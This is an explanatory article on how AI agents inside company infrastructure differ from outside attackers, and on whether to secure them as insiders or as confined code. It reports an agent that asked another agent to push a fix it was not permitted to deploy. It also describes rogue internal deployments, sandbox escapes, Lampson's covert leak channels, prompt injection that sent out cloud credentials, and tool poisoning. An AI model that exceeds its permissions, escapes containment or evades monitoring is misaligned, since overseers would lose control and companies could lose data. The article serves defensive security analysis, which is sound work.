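# An AI agent inside a computer system and an attacker outside it: what each can see, reach and use

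## Two starting points for an attack

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with a program and a set of tools. The model writes an action, such as a command, the program carries it out and returns the result, and the model writes the next action. Companies run agents inside their own computer systems to write software, handle documents and operate services, and AI developers also do so to find out what the agents can do. An agent that attacks the system around it starts from a different position than a hacker on the internet. It may already have an access key, or be on a network that the hacker would need weeks to reach. But it may also be in a locked-down environment where it can't fetch anything it lacks. Security researchers disagree about how much the starting point matters, and so about how well the defences companies built against outsiders will work against their own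 agents.

An attacker's *vantage point* is what it can see, reach and use before it has broken through any defences. An *inside agent* is an AI model that runs code or calls tools within the infrastructure it might attack. An *outside attacker* is a person, a group or an AI system that begins with no authorised access to the target. An AI system that someone launches against a stranger's network is therefore an outside attacker.

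Vantage point is also separate from motive. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda from the think tank RAND, the AI security company Irregular and others, allows for several ways in which an agent could come to attack its host. Someone could instruct it to attack, someone could manipulate its task so that attacking becomes the way to finish it, or its own objectives could be misaligned with what its operators want. A hacker who steers the agent uses the agent's vantage point, which he does not have himself.

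The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines a system's *attack surface* as the points on its boundary where an attacker can "try to enter, cause an effect on, or extract data from" it. Which points count depends on the attacker, because the attacker has to be able to reach them. A public login page is on everyone's attack surface, while an internal database with no connection to the internet is only on the surface of someone who already has access to the internal network. It is therefore more useful to define the attack surface as every interface through which a given attacker could affect the system.

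### How an outside intrusion proceeds

Most defenders describe intrusions in terms from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour that the US non-profit MITRE maintains. Its main unit is the tactic, which *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) defines as a short-term goal an attacker has during an attack. MITRE lists the tactics in order from reconnaissance to impact, and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, publishes a plain definition of each. Real intrusions repeat steps and return to earlier ones, but the order is a fair guide to what an outsider has to get through.

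An attack from outside begins with *reconnaissance*, in which the attacker collects information about the organisation, its staff and its infrastructure. Around the same time, the attacker buys, builds or steals what the operation will need, such as internet domains, email accounts and software. This is called *resource development*. The target has little chance to notice either activity, since most of the work happens on machines outside its control.

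*Initial access* is the break-in. CISA's examples are targeted phishing messages and weaknesses in public-facing web servers. Sometimes the weakness is a *zero-day*, a software flaw that someone finds or uses before those who could fix it know about it. The break-in gives the attacker a *foothold*, the first place inside the target where it can run code or use an account. A foothold may give little access if it is a junior employee's account, and the attacker may lose it when the employee changes the password. Attackers therefore usually take steps to keep the foothold (persistence) and set up a channel for sending it instructions (command and control).

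The attacker then tries to gain more rights than the foothold provides, which is called *privilege escalation*. On a Linux machine the usual target is "root", the account that may do anything on that machine. The attacker also explores the network and searches for credentials. These include passwords and *service credentials*, which are keys or tokens that let a program, rather than a person, use another system. Credentials make it easy to move from one compromised machine or account to others in the same network (*lateral movement*). CISA points out that an attacker who logs in with a valid credential is also harder to tell apart from somebody doing their job.

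The last part of an attack is the objective, which may be to copy data out or to alter or destroy something. Of these, only copying data out requires *egress*, which means network traffic leaving an environment or a route by which it can leave. At an AI developer, the most valuable thing to copy is often the *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model.

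### Which of these steps an inside agent skips

An outside attacker has to gain access to a system and then get code to run on it. An inside agent starts with access, and its operators give it the ability to run code. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) build this premise into their tests in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*. The agent can also skip part of the reconnaissance, because it can inspect directly what an outsider has to infer. It may not need a command channel either. Gekker and colleagues note that even an agent under a human attacker's influence might choose its own course without reporting back, which would remove a kind of traffic that defenders look for.

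The agent starts inside the outer defences that an outside attacker has to get through, but it still has to learn the layout of the network, obtain rights it lacks, move to other machines and reach its target. It often also faces a barrier that the outsider doesn't meet in the same form, because operators commonly place agents in a *sandbox*, an environment meant to confine whatever code runs there.

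Two of the skipped or altered steps are harder for the agent than for the outsider. The outsider can take its time over resource development, using its own machines and accounts, while a confined agent may have no chance to do it at all. Persistence is also difficult for the many agents whose environment the operator deletes after each task. These agents lose their foothold even if nobody notices it, whereas a human intruder worries that someone will find and close it.

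ATT&CK gives a rough idea of how much of an attack remains after entry, though it counts only kinds of behaviour. In the fourteen-column version of the matrix, the three columns up to and including initial access hold 30 of 250 entries, and the other 220 concern what happens after entry (some techniques appear in more than one column). MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April record that one later column, on avoiding defences, has since become two, which slightly increases the share of entries after initial access. The catalogue's history explains some of this imbalance. Strom and colleagues report that it grew out of a MITRE project to detect intruders who had already got in, and that material on the period before entry was added only in 2017. A count of techniques also doesn't measure effort, since initial access can take an outsider months, or an afternoon if a working password is for sale.

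The same document describes ATT&CK as focused on how *external* adversaries compromise and operate inside networks. The catalogue has since added AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques, as well as an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure, all listed in MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October. Still, someone who applies the row of tactics to an inside agent is using a sequence designed for attackers who start outside.

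### The parts of an agent deployment

What an inside agent can do depends mostly on how engineers laid out the system around it, and the phrase "an AI running on a server" describes that layout poorly.

The model's weights sit in the memory of accelerator machines, which are servers full of graphics processors or similar chips. Software on these machines runs input text through the model and returns text or, for some models, other output such as images. The model can't act directly on these machines, because the serving software passes its output on as data without executing it.

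A separate program, the *harness*, turns a model's output into action. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering account of the company's service for hosting agents, describes the harness as the loop that calls the model and routes its requests to the right infrastructure. When the model writes a command, the harness sends it to a sandbox as a name and an input. The sandbox runs the command and returns a string, and the harness calls the model again. A log outside both the sandbox and the harness records every event, so if either crashes, a new one can continue the work.

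The sandbox is usually a *container* or a *virtual machine*. A container is an isolated set of processes that shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the host machine. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, separated from the host by a program called a hypervisor. Containers start faster and use fewer resources, but a flaw in the shared kernel can break the isolation. Large operators run thousands of containers and use an *orchestration system*, such as Kubernetes, to start, connect and manage them across many machines. An attacker who controls the orchestration system also controls the containers it manages.

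The containers are surrounded by shared internal services and a network boundary. OpenAI described such an arrangement in its technical report on a July 2026 incident in which its own agents broke out of a test environment. Each run received its own container with a shell (a program for typing commands), Python, a browser and a way to install software. OpenAI controlled the network boundary separately from the container. The containers fetched software packages from internal mirrors, which hold copies of public packages, so they did not need to contact the public internet directly. Some workloads could also read web pages through a central cache. The strictness of the rules varied by workload, and many workloads used the same credential for the package mirror. A service like that mirror is convenient because every container can reach it, but this also means that every agent can try to attack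 it.

Running on a machine does not automatically give a model control of that machine, because the model's commands usually execute somewhere else. An agent with root in its container fully controls only that disposable container. To reach the accelerator machine that computes its next word, it needs a network path, a credential or a flaw to exploit, much as any other intruder would. In the tests by Marchand and colleagues, the evaluation software handles the model calls and the loop, and routes each shell command into a container inside a virtual machine. A model that escapes the container reaches the virtual machine but not the computer running the evaluation, and the model provider's servers, which answer the calls, are further away still.

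Engineers do not always build in this separation. Anthropic's first version put the harness, the log and the sandbox in a single container, so code that the model had written ran next to credentials. A prompt injection (hostile instructions that someone plants in material the agent reads) only had to get the model to read its own environment. An attacker could then use the tokens found there to start new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic considered giving the tokens narrower powers, but that would have meant assuming that a model could not do certain things with a limited token, and the company expected such assumptions to fail as models improved. It moved the tokens out of the agent's reach instead. Some are now in a vault outside the sandbox, and a proxy fetches them and makes the outside call on the agent's behalf. The agent can still use the service but cannot take the token.

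In other setups, the model's weights and the commands it runs are less separated. If someone downloads the weights, runs the model on a personal computer and lets it execute commands there without a sandbox, both are on the same machine. Even when software separates them carefully, they may still share hardware. Two containers on one host, for example, may share a processor and its memory, which makes a *side channel* possible, where information leaks through timing, power use, shared memory or another physical effect of computation.

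### Three positions inside

"Inside" covers at least three quite different situations, and a good deal of argument about inside agents comes from people picturing different ones.

An agent *confined for testing* has the least access outside its container and the most freedom inside it. The agents that Marchand and colleagues tested had a shell, standard command-line utilities and, in most tasks, root rights inside the container. They could reach the internet but had no search tool. Each attempt ended when the model reached its limit of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), which was 2.5 million in the original runs and 100 million for models the team added later. These limits made escape harder, but the agents knew that they were in a container and that escape was the goal, and no one was watching for intrusions. Developers also often switch off safeguards for such tests.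 OpenAI ran its cyber evaluations without the filters that block dangerous requests in its products, to measure the most the models could do.

An agent *deployed at a customer* works across two organisations. The AI developer typically keeps the weights, and with a hosted service like Anthropic's it also runs the harness, while the customer owns the files and systems the agent works on. Some of Anthropic's customers wanted agents to work inside their own private clouds. Under the single-container design, they had to join their network to Anthropic's or run the harness themselves. After the split, Anthropic could keep running the harness and connect it to the customer's environment. Such an agent is largely an insider at the customer, but to the developer's infrastructure it is closer to a client's program.

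The agent doing *engineering work with employee-like access* is the one that worries people most. It is usually found in internal deployment, where a developer makes an AI system available only within its own organisation. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) notes that a system used internally may have different safeguards, tools and permissions from the version customers get. OpenAI's internal coding agents can enter selected company systems and read the documentation and code behind safeguards, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). Such an agent can have fewer barriers between its sandbox and the accelerator machines without any break-in, because an agent that maintains the software serving the models needs rights over the machines where that software runs.

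Like any AI attacker, inside or outside the system, all three kinds of agent work at machine speed, do not tire, can run in many copies at once and have no bodies. Gekker and colleagues observe that an agent cannot plug in a USB device or follow an employee through a secure door unless a person helps.

The table shows typical starting conditions, before anyone has breached any defenses. Deployments differ a lot, most of all in egress. Test environments range from no internet access to open access.

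| | Agent confined for testing | Agent deployed at a customer | Agent with employee-like access | Outside attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Access** | A shell in a sandbox, often with root there; sometimes a shared credential for an internal service | The customer's files and services that the task requires, in some designs through a proxy that holds the credentials | Code repositories, internal tools and selected company systems | Only what the public can reach |
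| **Knowledge** | Public source code and documentation from training; whatever the sandbox reveals | The same, plus the customer's own code and documents | The same as the test agent, plus internal code and documentation, sometimes including that of the safeguards | Public information, and anything that reconnaissance, purchase or theft adds |
| **Tools** | Standard utilities, software from a mirror where the rules permit it, and programs it writes itself | The tools that the customer and the host connect | The tools of a software engineer at the company | Any software, hardware or AI system it can obtain; physical presence, if people are involved |
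| **Egress** | Anything from none to open internet | What the customer's and the host's network rules allow | What the engineering work requires, across a boundary the company controls | Its own internet connection from the start; a route out of the target only after entry |
| **Time** | One run with a token limit, though operators may start many runs | The length of a task or session | Continuing work, over many sessions and copies | As long as its money and patience last |

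## The view that the agent is an insider

An agent with an employee's access looks much like an employee to a security team. It acts under a valid identity, works on internal systems, and has ordinary work reasons to use the sensitive ones. Several researchers and executives conclude that companies should defend against such agents roughly as they defend against their own staff.

*I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on what AI security can borrow from personnel security, uses a standard definition of an insider as a person whom an organisation trusts with legitimate access and who may exploit that access in ways that cause harm. It notes that the definition works just as well with "entity" in place of "person". An agent can therefore be an insider without resembling a person in any deeper way. Anthropic's risk report of April 2026 describes such a threat, in which a model with powerful access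 inside an organisation uses that access to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions.

### Users, engineers and AI workers

Buck Shlegeris makes the fullest argument for this view in *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans* (2025). He runs Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are working against their operators. Shlegeris distinguishes two kinds of security that large companies practise.

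Security against outsiders relies on fixed rules that software enforces for everybody. A Facebook user should not be able to read a stranger's private messages, whatever they type into the box for new posts. A customer who rents a machine from Amazon's cloud should not be able to reach another customer's private storage, whatever code they run. These rules should hold even if nobody at the company notices an attempt to break them. Companies need this protection because they have far more users than staff, and they can build it because each user needs only a few restricted kinds of access.

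The same companies use security from insiders to guard against their engineers, who need much more varied access than users do. Some engineers administer the machines that hold user data and could abuse their administrator rights. Many write code that will later run on those machines and could slip something harmful into it. Companies therefore require several engineers to approve a sensitive command and a reviewer to read new code before it gets near sensitive data. These checks take a lot of human labour, but there are fewer engineers than users. Engineers also can't keep probing the defences until an attack works, because a company that catches one of them trying can fire them or have them arrested.

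Shlegeris presents these as the ends of a spectrum. Companies also pay people to investigate strange behaviour by outsiders, and they build administrative tools that let engineers do routine jobs by choosing from actions known to be safe.

Shlegeris argued that AI workers combine the hard parts of securing a company against its employees and against its users. To do an engineer's job, they will need something like an engineer's access, which gives them a large attack surface that fixed rules can't cover. They will also be as numerous as users, so they will outnumber the people who are supposed to check them. He thought security staff at AI companies were failing to prepare for this. When they described how they would deploy AI engineers, they often imagined the AIs working through a small, locked-down set of systems, which is how one treats an outsider. He called his claim about access a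 guess and said he wasn't sure he was right. He also granted that companies have several advantages over their AIs, which AI control researchers try to use.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives a rough idea of what happens when people have too much to check. Claude Code, the company's coding tool, originally asked users for permission before it wrote a file, ran a command or used the network. Users approved about 93% of the requests, and the more requests they saw, the less attention they paid to each. These users were supervising an agent on their own machine, so the figure doesn't directly measure how carefully an engineer reviews a colleague's code. But the result suggests that adding more approvals is a poor solution when reviewers are outnumbered.

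Readers who replied to Shlegeris pointed to another weakness in this view. If one developer in a hundred keeps releasing insecure code, the company can fire that developer and lose 1% of its team, but a hundred agents running on the same model share the fault, so any remedy has to apply to all of them. One reader also wrote that an accountant and an electrician would struggle to agree on a scheme to enrich themselves at your expense, but that it would be much easier if they shared a brain. This matters for any rule that requires a second approval, because such a rule assumes that the second approver decides independently.

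### Why access to the weights matters most

A year earlier, Shlegeris had explained what he feared an agent might do with broad access. His post *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* defines a *rogue deployment* as one in which a model runs without the safety measures its developer applies to every authorised use. For example, a thief could run stolen weights on his own servers, or an agent could start an unsupervised copy of itself inside the developer's datacenter.

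He considers the second case underrated. Causing a catastrophe takes a lot of work, he argues, which gives the company many chances to notice. But an agent that already has the weights and some computing power could start a rogue deployment with about twenty lines of simple code. Copying the weights out of the datacenter may be much harder, since the files are large and the company can cap how much data leaves, but an agent that runs a copy of itself inside doesn't need to do that. An outside attacker who can't steal a model can also use it in place, but he has to break in first.

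The company knows where its own datacenter is and can shut the whole place down, but it can't do that to a copy running on somebody else's machines. Shlegeris also thinks that defences against rogue employees and outside hackers might mostly be enough to deal with AIs of roughly human ability that pursue hidden aims. In his view, rogue internal deployments are probably a big problem if AIs do a lot of research with direct access to the weights, but may not be if the AIs can do that work through a narrower interface.

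### What agents could reach in early 2026

The best evidence on the access that companies actually give AI agents comes from the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities. For an assessment covering 16 February to 16 March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and non-public information about how the companies used AI.

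Meyers (2026) reports in *A CEO Perspective on METR's Frontier AI Risk Findings* that the agents had permissions comparable to a human employee's. METR saw none of the four companies strictly limit permissions for every agent. An agent typically had about the same rights as whoever had started it. One company was a partial exception because it gave its agents their own login credentials, with tailored limits. In a related METR survey of people who work with advanced agents, roughly 40% said they let agents run any command when the stakes were low.

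The weights had more protection. Wiblin (2026), in *Landmark new METR report*, explains that Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve access to them, so an agent that had inherited one researcher's permissions would still have needed someone else's approval. Google DeepMind planned a similar rule, and Wiblin knew of none at Meta. At the two companies that had the rule, an agent acting alone could not take the easiest route in Shlegeris's argument. It could still use the ordinary tools of the employee who had launched it, including those for starting jobs on the company's cloud machines.

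Wiblin estimates that an agent can get roughly as much computing power as its human user could. METR concluded that agents at the time could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, which it defines as groups of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. But the agents could not have made such a deployment robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), they couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going once the company made shutting it down a high priority.

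This split follows from what the agents were good at. They completed projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check, as in rewriting a program or finding software flaws. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating what an opponent would do. Ordinary business tasks exposed the same weakness. Meyers recounts a test in which Redwood Research gave a model $5,000, a computer with internet access and four days to make as much money as it could. It made nothing in any of four attempts.

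So the agents had real permissions inside the system but lacked the judgement of a competent human insider. However, METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and it tentatively planned another assessment for late 2026.

The four companies could redact non-public information about themselves, and any of them could have withdrawn from the exercise without METR announcing it. This casts little doubt on the finding about permissions, which none of them had an obvious reason to exaggerate. A bigger limitation is that METR recorded the access companies chose to give, which doesn't show whether the agents needed all of it for their work.

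### Nadella's version of the argument

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, took up the idea in an essay published on X on 10 October 2026, "Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era", according to NDTV Profit's *'AI Models Must Be Governed Like Insider Threats'* (2026). In the preceding months, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed incidents in which their models broke into other organisations' systems. The July incident at OpenAI alone involved more than a thousand agents, according to Financial Express' *'Insider risks': Microsoft CEO demands kill switch mechanism for advanced AI models*. That number makes the comparison with users rather than staff look reasonable.

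Nadella argues that engineers can trace what traditional software does to a particular piece of code, but nobody can trace a model's output to particular training data or weights. Companies nonetheless give models sensitive data and let them take important actions. He therefore wants companies to treat all frontier models as insider risks, "not because they are necessarily malicious", but because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or fall under an attacker's control. *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a passage in which he wrote that companies already know how to manage powerful insiders by establishing who they are, limiting what they may do, keeping a log and setting boundaries around them.

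The danger of an attacker taking control of an agent is well documented. In a February 2026 exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine instructions. One step sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude carried out that step in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic points out that a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same, and that the model had little reason to be suspicious because the request came from the person it was working for.

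Nadella's remedies treat the agent less like an insider than his title suggests. He wants companies to assume that a model is compromised and to contain it from the start. The limits on what the model can reach should sit outside it, where it can't change them or grant itself new permissions, and an authorised person should always be able to stop it mid-task. No model should check its own work. Few employers treat their staff with this much suspicion, and many of these measures would suit the locked-down infrastructure that Shlegeris heard security teams describe. The two men agree that the agent is in an insider's position, but differ on whether companies can still defend themselves largely with fixed limits. Nadella does not say how narrow those limits could be before the agent stopped being useful.

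### Does useful work need broad access?

Several replies to Shlegeris deny that an agent needs broad access to be useful. One suggests that a company might divide the work among agents with different permissions. Some could read parts of the code, test changes in a sandbox and propose them, while others could approve or reject the proposals. Another group would control sensitive data and release it only for experiments with a good justification. Another reader guessed, using a rule of thumb rather than measurements, that a company could get at least 80% of the benefit from no more than 20% of the access. This reader suggested that the agent should ask when it thinks more access would help.

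The objection has some weight because software firms already restrict their own developers' access. Most don't give every developer root on the live servers and full control of the database, even though the team would release features faster that way. They also have each change approved by someone other than the developer who wrote it. The main reason is that a junior developer can wreck a database with one careless command, a risk that applies to agents too, whatever their motives.

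Dan Smith, another commenter, goes further and argues that agents need less access than people. A human employee has to see the wider context to stay motivated, and would quit a job that meant repeating one step a thousand times and asking permission each time. An agent would keep doing it. It can also learn a task's background from documents in moments and request access to specific database rows with hardly any delay. Smith adds that people act slowly and suffer socially when they harm their colleagues, and that companies rely on both when they trust an employee with broad rights.

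hmartyb was more dismissive, replying that AI is a tool like a script or a macro and that people who call it an insider misunderstand how IT departments work. But the insider view depends on the agent's access, and even a script can do as much damage as an administrator if it holds the administrator's credentials. Neither Nadella's argument nor the personnel-security definition requires the agent to have a grudge.

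Shlegeris's defenders mostly accept that companies could divide access but doubt that they will. When an agent lacks a permission it needs, a person has to step in and becomes the bottleneck. They argue that one agent that does a whole job will probably work better than a chain of restricted ones, and will be cheaper and easier to set up. The pressure to give agents broad access is strongest at AI developers, where Stix and colleagues expect a "winner takes all" race, because a company that automates its researchers' work can use the gains to pull further ahead.

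Anthropic's May 2026 account of its containment methods is good evidence for this. A year earlier, the company would have rejected outright the idea of giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service. By the time of the account, such access was routine, and Anthropic reported that it had made its developers more productive. The company reasoned that as agents take on work that once needed a person or a team, holding them back means giving up more of the benefits, until it becomes better to deploy them, provided that the company can limit the damage an agent might do.

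Yet Anthropic also divides access by role. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton, the company's deputy head of information security, reports that Claude writes about 80% of the code that Anthropic merges. He describes the company's agents as "a new type of insider threat". His rule is to give each agent a single-purpose identity with only the permissions its job requires. The agent that responds to alerts, for example, can read production logs, write documents and post in company channels. It can diagnose a fault and sometimes write the fix, but it can't deploy it.

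After a model upgrade, this agent messaged another instance of Claude over Slack, unprompted, and asked it to push the fix. The second agent had permission to write code, but a human review step stopped the change, as Anthropic had intended. Both sides can cite this case. The division of roles worked because a person had to review the change, but the first agent could do more than its listed permissions suggested, since it could talk to an agent with different ones. Clinton concluded that a company has to count access to other agents as part of an agent's own access.

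Human review is also becoming rarer. Anthropic found that it limited how fast developers could work, so the company now reserves it for regulated or critical code. Several narrowly focused agents review the rest, and people read a sample of the approvals. Clinton argues that this catches bugs that human reviewers used to miss, and he may well be right. But for a growing share of the code, one agent writes it and others approve it, often running on the same family of models.

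Shlegeris's prediction about what companies would do has held up well, since METR saw broad permissions at all four developers less than a year after he made it. There is much less evidence for his claim about what the work requires, and Clinton's single-purpose agents are some evidence against it.

### Evidence that would decide it

An AI developer could test this directly and fairly easily. It could give the same agents a few hundred real tasks from its own engineering backlog twice, once with an employee's permissions and once with permissions fitted to a role, and compare how many tasks they finished, how long they took and how often a person had to step in. If the restricted agents did nearly as well, the objectors would be right, and broad access would be a convenience that companies could give up. If people had to step in on every third task, the limits would probably erode, however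 good the policy looked. Neither Shlegeris nor his critics offered such a measurement.

Records that companies presumably already hold would help too. Companies could count how many of an agent's permissions go unused. If the share is large, they could withdraw access with little disruption. They could also track how often agents ask for more access and how often someone refuses. A repeat of METR's assessment would show whether other companies have followed the one with separate agent credentials, and whether the two-person rule for weights remains in place once agents run most of the experiments.

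How much access an agent needs may well depend on its work. An agent that fixes a billing page can probably do so with a small part of the code and a test database. An agent that studies how a model behaves, or tries to train a better one, works with the model's weights, and a company probably could not deny it all access to them without stopping the research.

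## The view that the agent is untrusted code to be confined

Cloud providers run strangers' programs on their machines. Amazon doesn't vet a customer's code before running it and has to assume that some customers are criminals, so it relies on isolation to keep each customer's program away from everything else. A company could treat an AI agent like a hostile customer. It would let the agent run any code in a sandbox built so that nothing run there can affect other systems.

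In *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans*, Shlegeris doubts that agents can do an engineer's work under such restrictions. If they can, the company is much better off than if it had to supervise them like staff. It doesn't need to know whether an agent has hidden aims or has been compromised by a prompt injection, and it doesn't need a reviewer for every few agents, since software applies the same rule to ten thousand agents as to one. The company also has more power over its agents than Amazon has over its cloud customers. A customer has their own computers and internet connection and can study the cloud at leisure, while an agent's operator can cut off its network, log every command and delete its environment after the task.

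A commenter with a background in enterprise IT pointed out another benefit of running the model's tools on separate machines from the model itself. The agent then has no legitimate reason to act on the machines that run the model, so any sign of its influence there deserves investigation.

### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer scientists worked on this problem long before cloud computing. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data and wants to stop the program from passing the data to its owner. If the program does its job badly, the wrong output is at least evidence for a complaint, but a leak generally leaves no sign. Lampson, then at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, listed seven ways in which the program could leak:

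- It remembers the data and hands it over when its owner next calls it.
- It writes the data into a permanent file in the owner's directory.
- It writes a temporary file, which the owner reads before the job ends.
- It sends a message to another program that the owner controls.
- It encodes the data in the bill for its services, since the owner gets a copy.
- It opens and closes files that the owner's program can also try to open. Whether a file is in use then carries one bit of information.
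- It varies how hard it works the machine, and another program running at the same time picks up the signal from changes in speed.

Most of these leaks use storage that the system maintains. The bill is a legitimate channel, which exists to carry information to the owner. The last leak uses what Lampson named a *covert channel*, something that nobody intended for communication. He noted that a covert channel works with any signal above zero, because a suitable code can get a message through the noise, though perhaps very slowly.

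Lampson found the obvious solution, total isolation, "quite impractical". A totally isolated program may not call any other program, but even reading a file involves the supervisor, roughly what is now called the kernel. He proposed looser rules. Any program that the confined one calls must be either trustworthy or confined too. The customer must determine what the program puts into legitimate and covert channels, and the supervisor must enforce this, even if it has to slow the program down. A customer who can't tolerate the slowdown can accept some leakage and limit its rate.

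These rules show where an agent is harder to confine than Lampson's program. Lampson required a confined program to keep no memory between calls, but many agents read notes or logs from earlier sessions. He also thought a system could restrict the bill to "a few bits or tens of bits". A coding agent's legitimate output is often thousands of lines of code, and no company can cut that to tens of bits and still get any work out of the agent. Other people will also run that code with more rights than the agent had.

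### Containment for AI systems

Lampson concentrated on leaks because he thought designers already knew well enough how to stop an untrusted program from reading or changing other people's data. Later evidence casts doubt on this. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) searched a public database of software flaws for common sandboxing and virtualisation products. Every major product they checked had had critical vulnerabilities within the previous two years. They saw no reason to think any of them would contain a system smarter than people.

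They therefore proposed combining several dissimilar barriers, so that one flaw would not open the whole system. They also wanted *tripwires*, monitors that shut the AI down if, for example, code runs where it shouldn't. The two work well together because an agent that gets through the first barrier and sets off a tripwire loses its progress, so it can't gradually work its way out.

The guidelines sort containment by how much it gets in researchers' way. *Light* containment, which includes virtual machines, firewalls and software sandboxes, is convenient enough that people will use it readily. *Medium* containment adds modest burdens, such as specialised hardware or redundant real-time supervision from outside. *Heavy* containment is meant to hold even against a superintelligence, and might limit the AI to answering a few yes-or-no questions in shuffled order. Babcock and colleagues expected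 competition to rule out heavy containment, because anyone who used it would fall behind. So far they have been right, since most of what companies now use to confine agents would count as light.

They also explained that disconnecting an AI from the internet isn't enough, because it could still tamper with the test it is taking, the monitoring or the hardware. They were particularly worried about graphics processors, because the software that drives these chips is complicated and needs low-level access to the machine. An agent needs a graphics processor in its sandbox for tasks like training models, but not for editing a website.

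Language models train on large amounts of public text and code, including the documentation of common sandboxing software. This makes it harder to hide the details of the containment from an AI, which Babcock and colleagues thought developers could do because they choose everything it learns from. Babcock and colleagues saw containment as a way to test AI systems until developers had better reasons to trust them, not as a long-term solution.

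### What separates a tenant from the host

To open a file or send data over a network, a program has to make a *system call*, which is a request to a kernel. The main isolation technologies differ in which kernel handles these calls.

*CRA Guide* describes containers as regular processes with restrictions and suggests thinking of them as process sandboxes, not lightweight virtual machines. Linux *namespaces* give a container its own view of files, processes and network connections, and *control groups* limit how much memory and processor time it can use. NCC Group's *Understanding Hardening Linux Containers* describes further restrictions, including one that removes some of root's usual powers inside the container. When a program in the container makes a system call, the host's own kernel checks these restrictions and carries out the request if they allow it.

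The shared kernel is therefore one possible way out of a container. Another is the *runtime*, the software that sets containers up. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes a 2024 flaw in runc, a common runtime, that let a malicious container reach the host's files. The developers have since fixed it, but sandboxes for agents often rely on the same software.

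Google's gVisor puts a second kernel between the container and the host's kernel. This second kernel runs as an ordinary program on the host, so engineers call it a *user-space kernel*. *Why Sandboxing Matters for AI Agents*, on dsm-promo.pages.dev, explains that gVisor intercepts every system call from the container and handles it with its own code, which covers only some of what Linux can do. gVisor still needs the host's kernel for some work, but sends it a much narrower range of requests. An attacker who finds a flaw in an obscure part of the host's kernel therefore probably can't reach it. To escape, the attacker would usually have to break gVisor first and then find a flaw in the part of the host's kernel that remains exposed. Some programs won't run in gVisor because they need system calls it doesn't offer.

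Amazon's Firecracker runs each workload in a small virtual machine, or *microVM*, that starts in about an eighth of a second. The workload's system calls go to a kernel inside the virtual machine. An agent that takes over this kernel controls only a virtual machine that the operator already planned to delete. To reach the host, it needs a flaw in the hypervisor or in the software that provides the virtual machine's disk and network connection. This code is much smaller than a full Linux kernel, and Amazon wrote Firecracker in Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors. ITOps Times attributes more than half of the vulnerabilities in low-level systems to such errors. The virtual machines on a host still share its physical processor and memory, so side channels like the last leak on Lampson's list remain possible.

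Security advice from before AI agents already treated virtual machines as stronger confinement than ordinary containers. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, said that containers separate tasks but don't necessarily provide full security isolation, which virtual machines typically do. *PCI Kubernetes Section9 Runtime Security* (2022), a guide to container advice from the payment card industry, recommends considering a hypervisor or a dedicated sandbox such as gVisor for high-risk workloads. According to *CRA Guide*, Amazon and the hosting company Fly put some customers' containers inside lightweight virtual machines called microVMs. The success of the cloud is therefore a good argument for confining agents in virtual machines, but a much weaker one for confining them in ordinary containers.

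The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) makes a similar distinction, offering container tools for general agent evaluations and virtual machines for high-risk ones. When it described these tools, it worried mainly that agents would damage infrastructure by accident, but it was also increasingly running tests in which agents deliberately tried to escape.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on autonomous agents in August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems did things nobody had approved. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the NCSC wants agents to run in sandboxes at all times. It warns that agents might find and exploit weaknesses in the sandbox, so it recommends several layers of isolation and regular checks of their configuration. A container alone does not meet that advice. The NCSC also provides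 a four-level scale for isolating an agent's computing, from running alongside other workloads with no isolation to running on dedicated hardware.

### What a useful agent needs from outside

The comparison with a cloud customer is flawed because companies deploy agents to change the companies' own systems, and for that the agents need resources from outside the sandbox. A cloud customer brings their own software and data and takes away the results. Amazon, for example, doesn't let its customers edit its billing system.

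A coding agent's ordinary work can require its operator to weaken its confinement. The agent needs software packages, which is why OpenAI's test containers could reach an internal mirror. It may also need to start containers of its own to test what it has written. Docker, which makes container software, explains that running containers inside a container this way means giving the outer one elevated permissions, which "dramatically weakens the isolation".

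Many agents use tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to other software. In one study that Rashidi covers, researchers examined 1,899 open-source MCP servers, the programs that offer such tools. They found conventional vulnerabilities in 7.2% of the servers and signs of *tool poisoning*, where a tool's description contains malicious instructions for the model, in 5.5%. Under Lampson's rule, a company would have to trust each of these programs or confine it as well.

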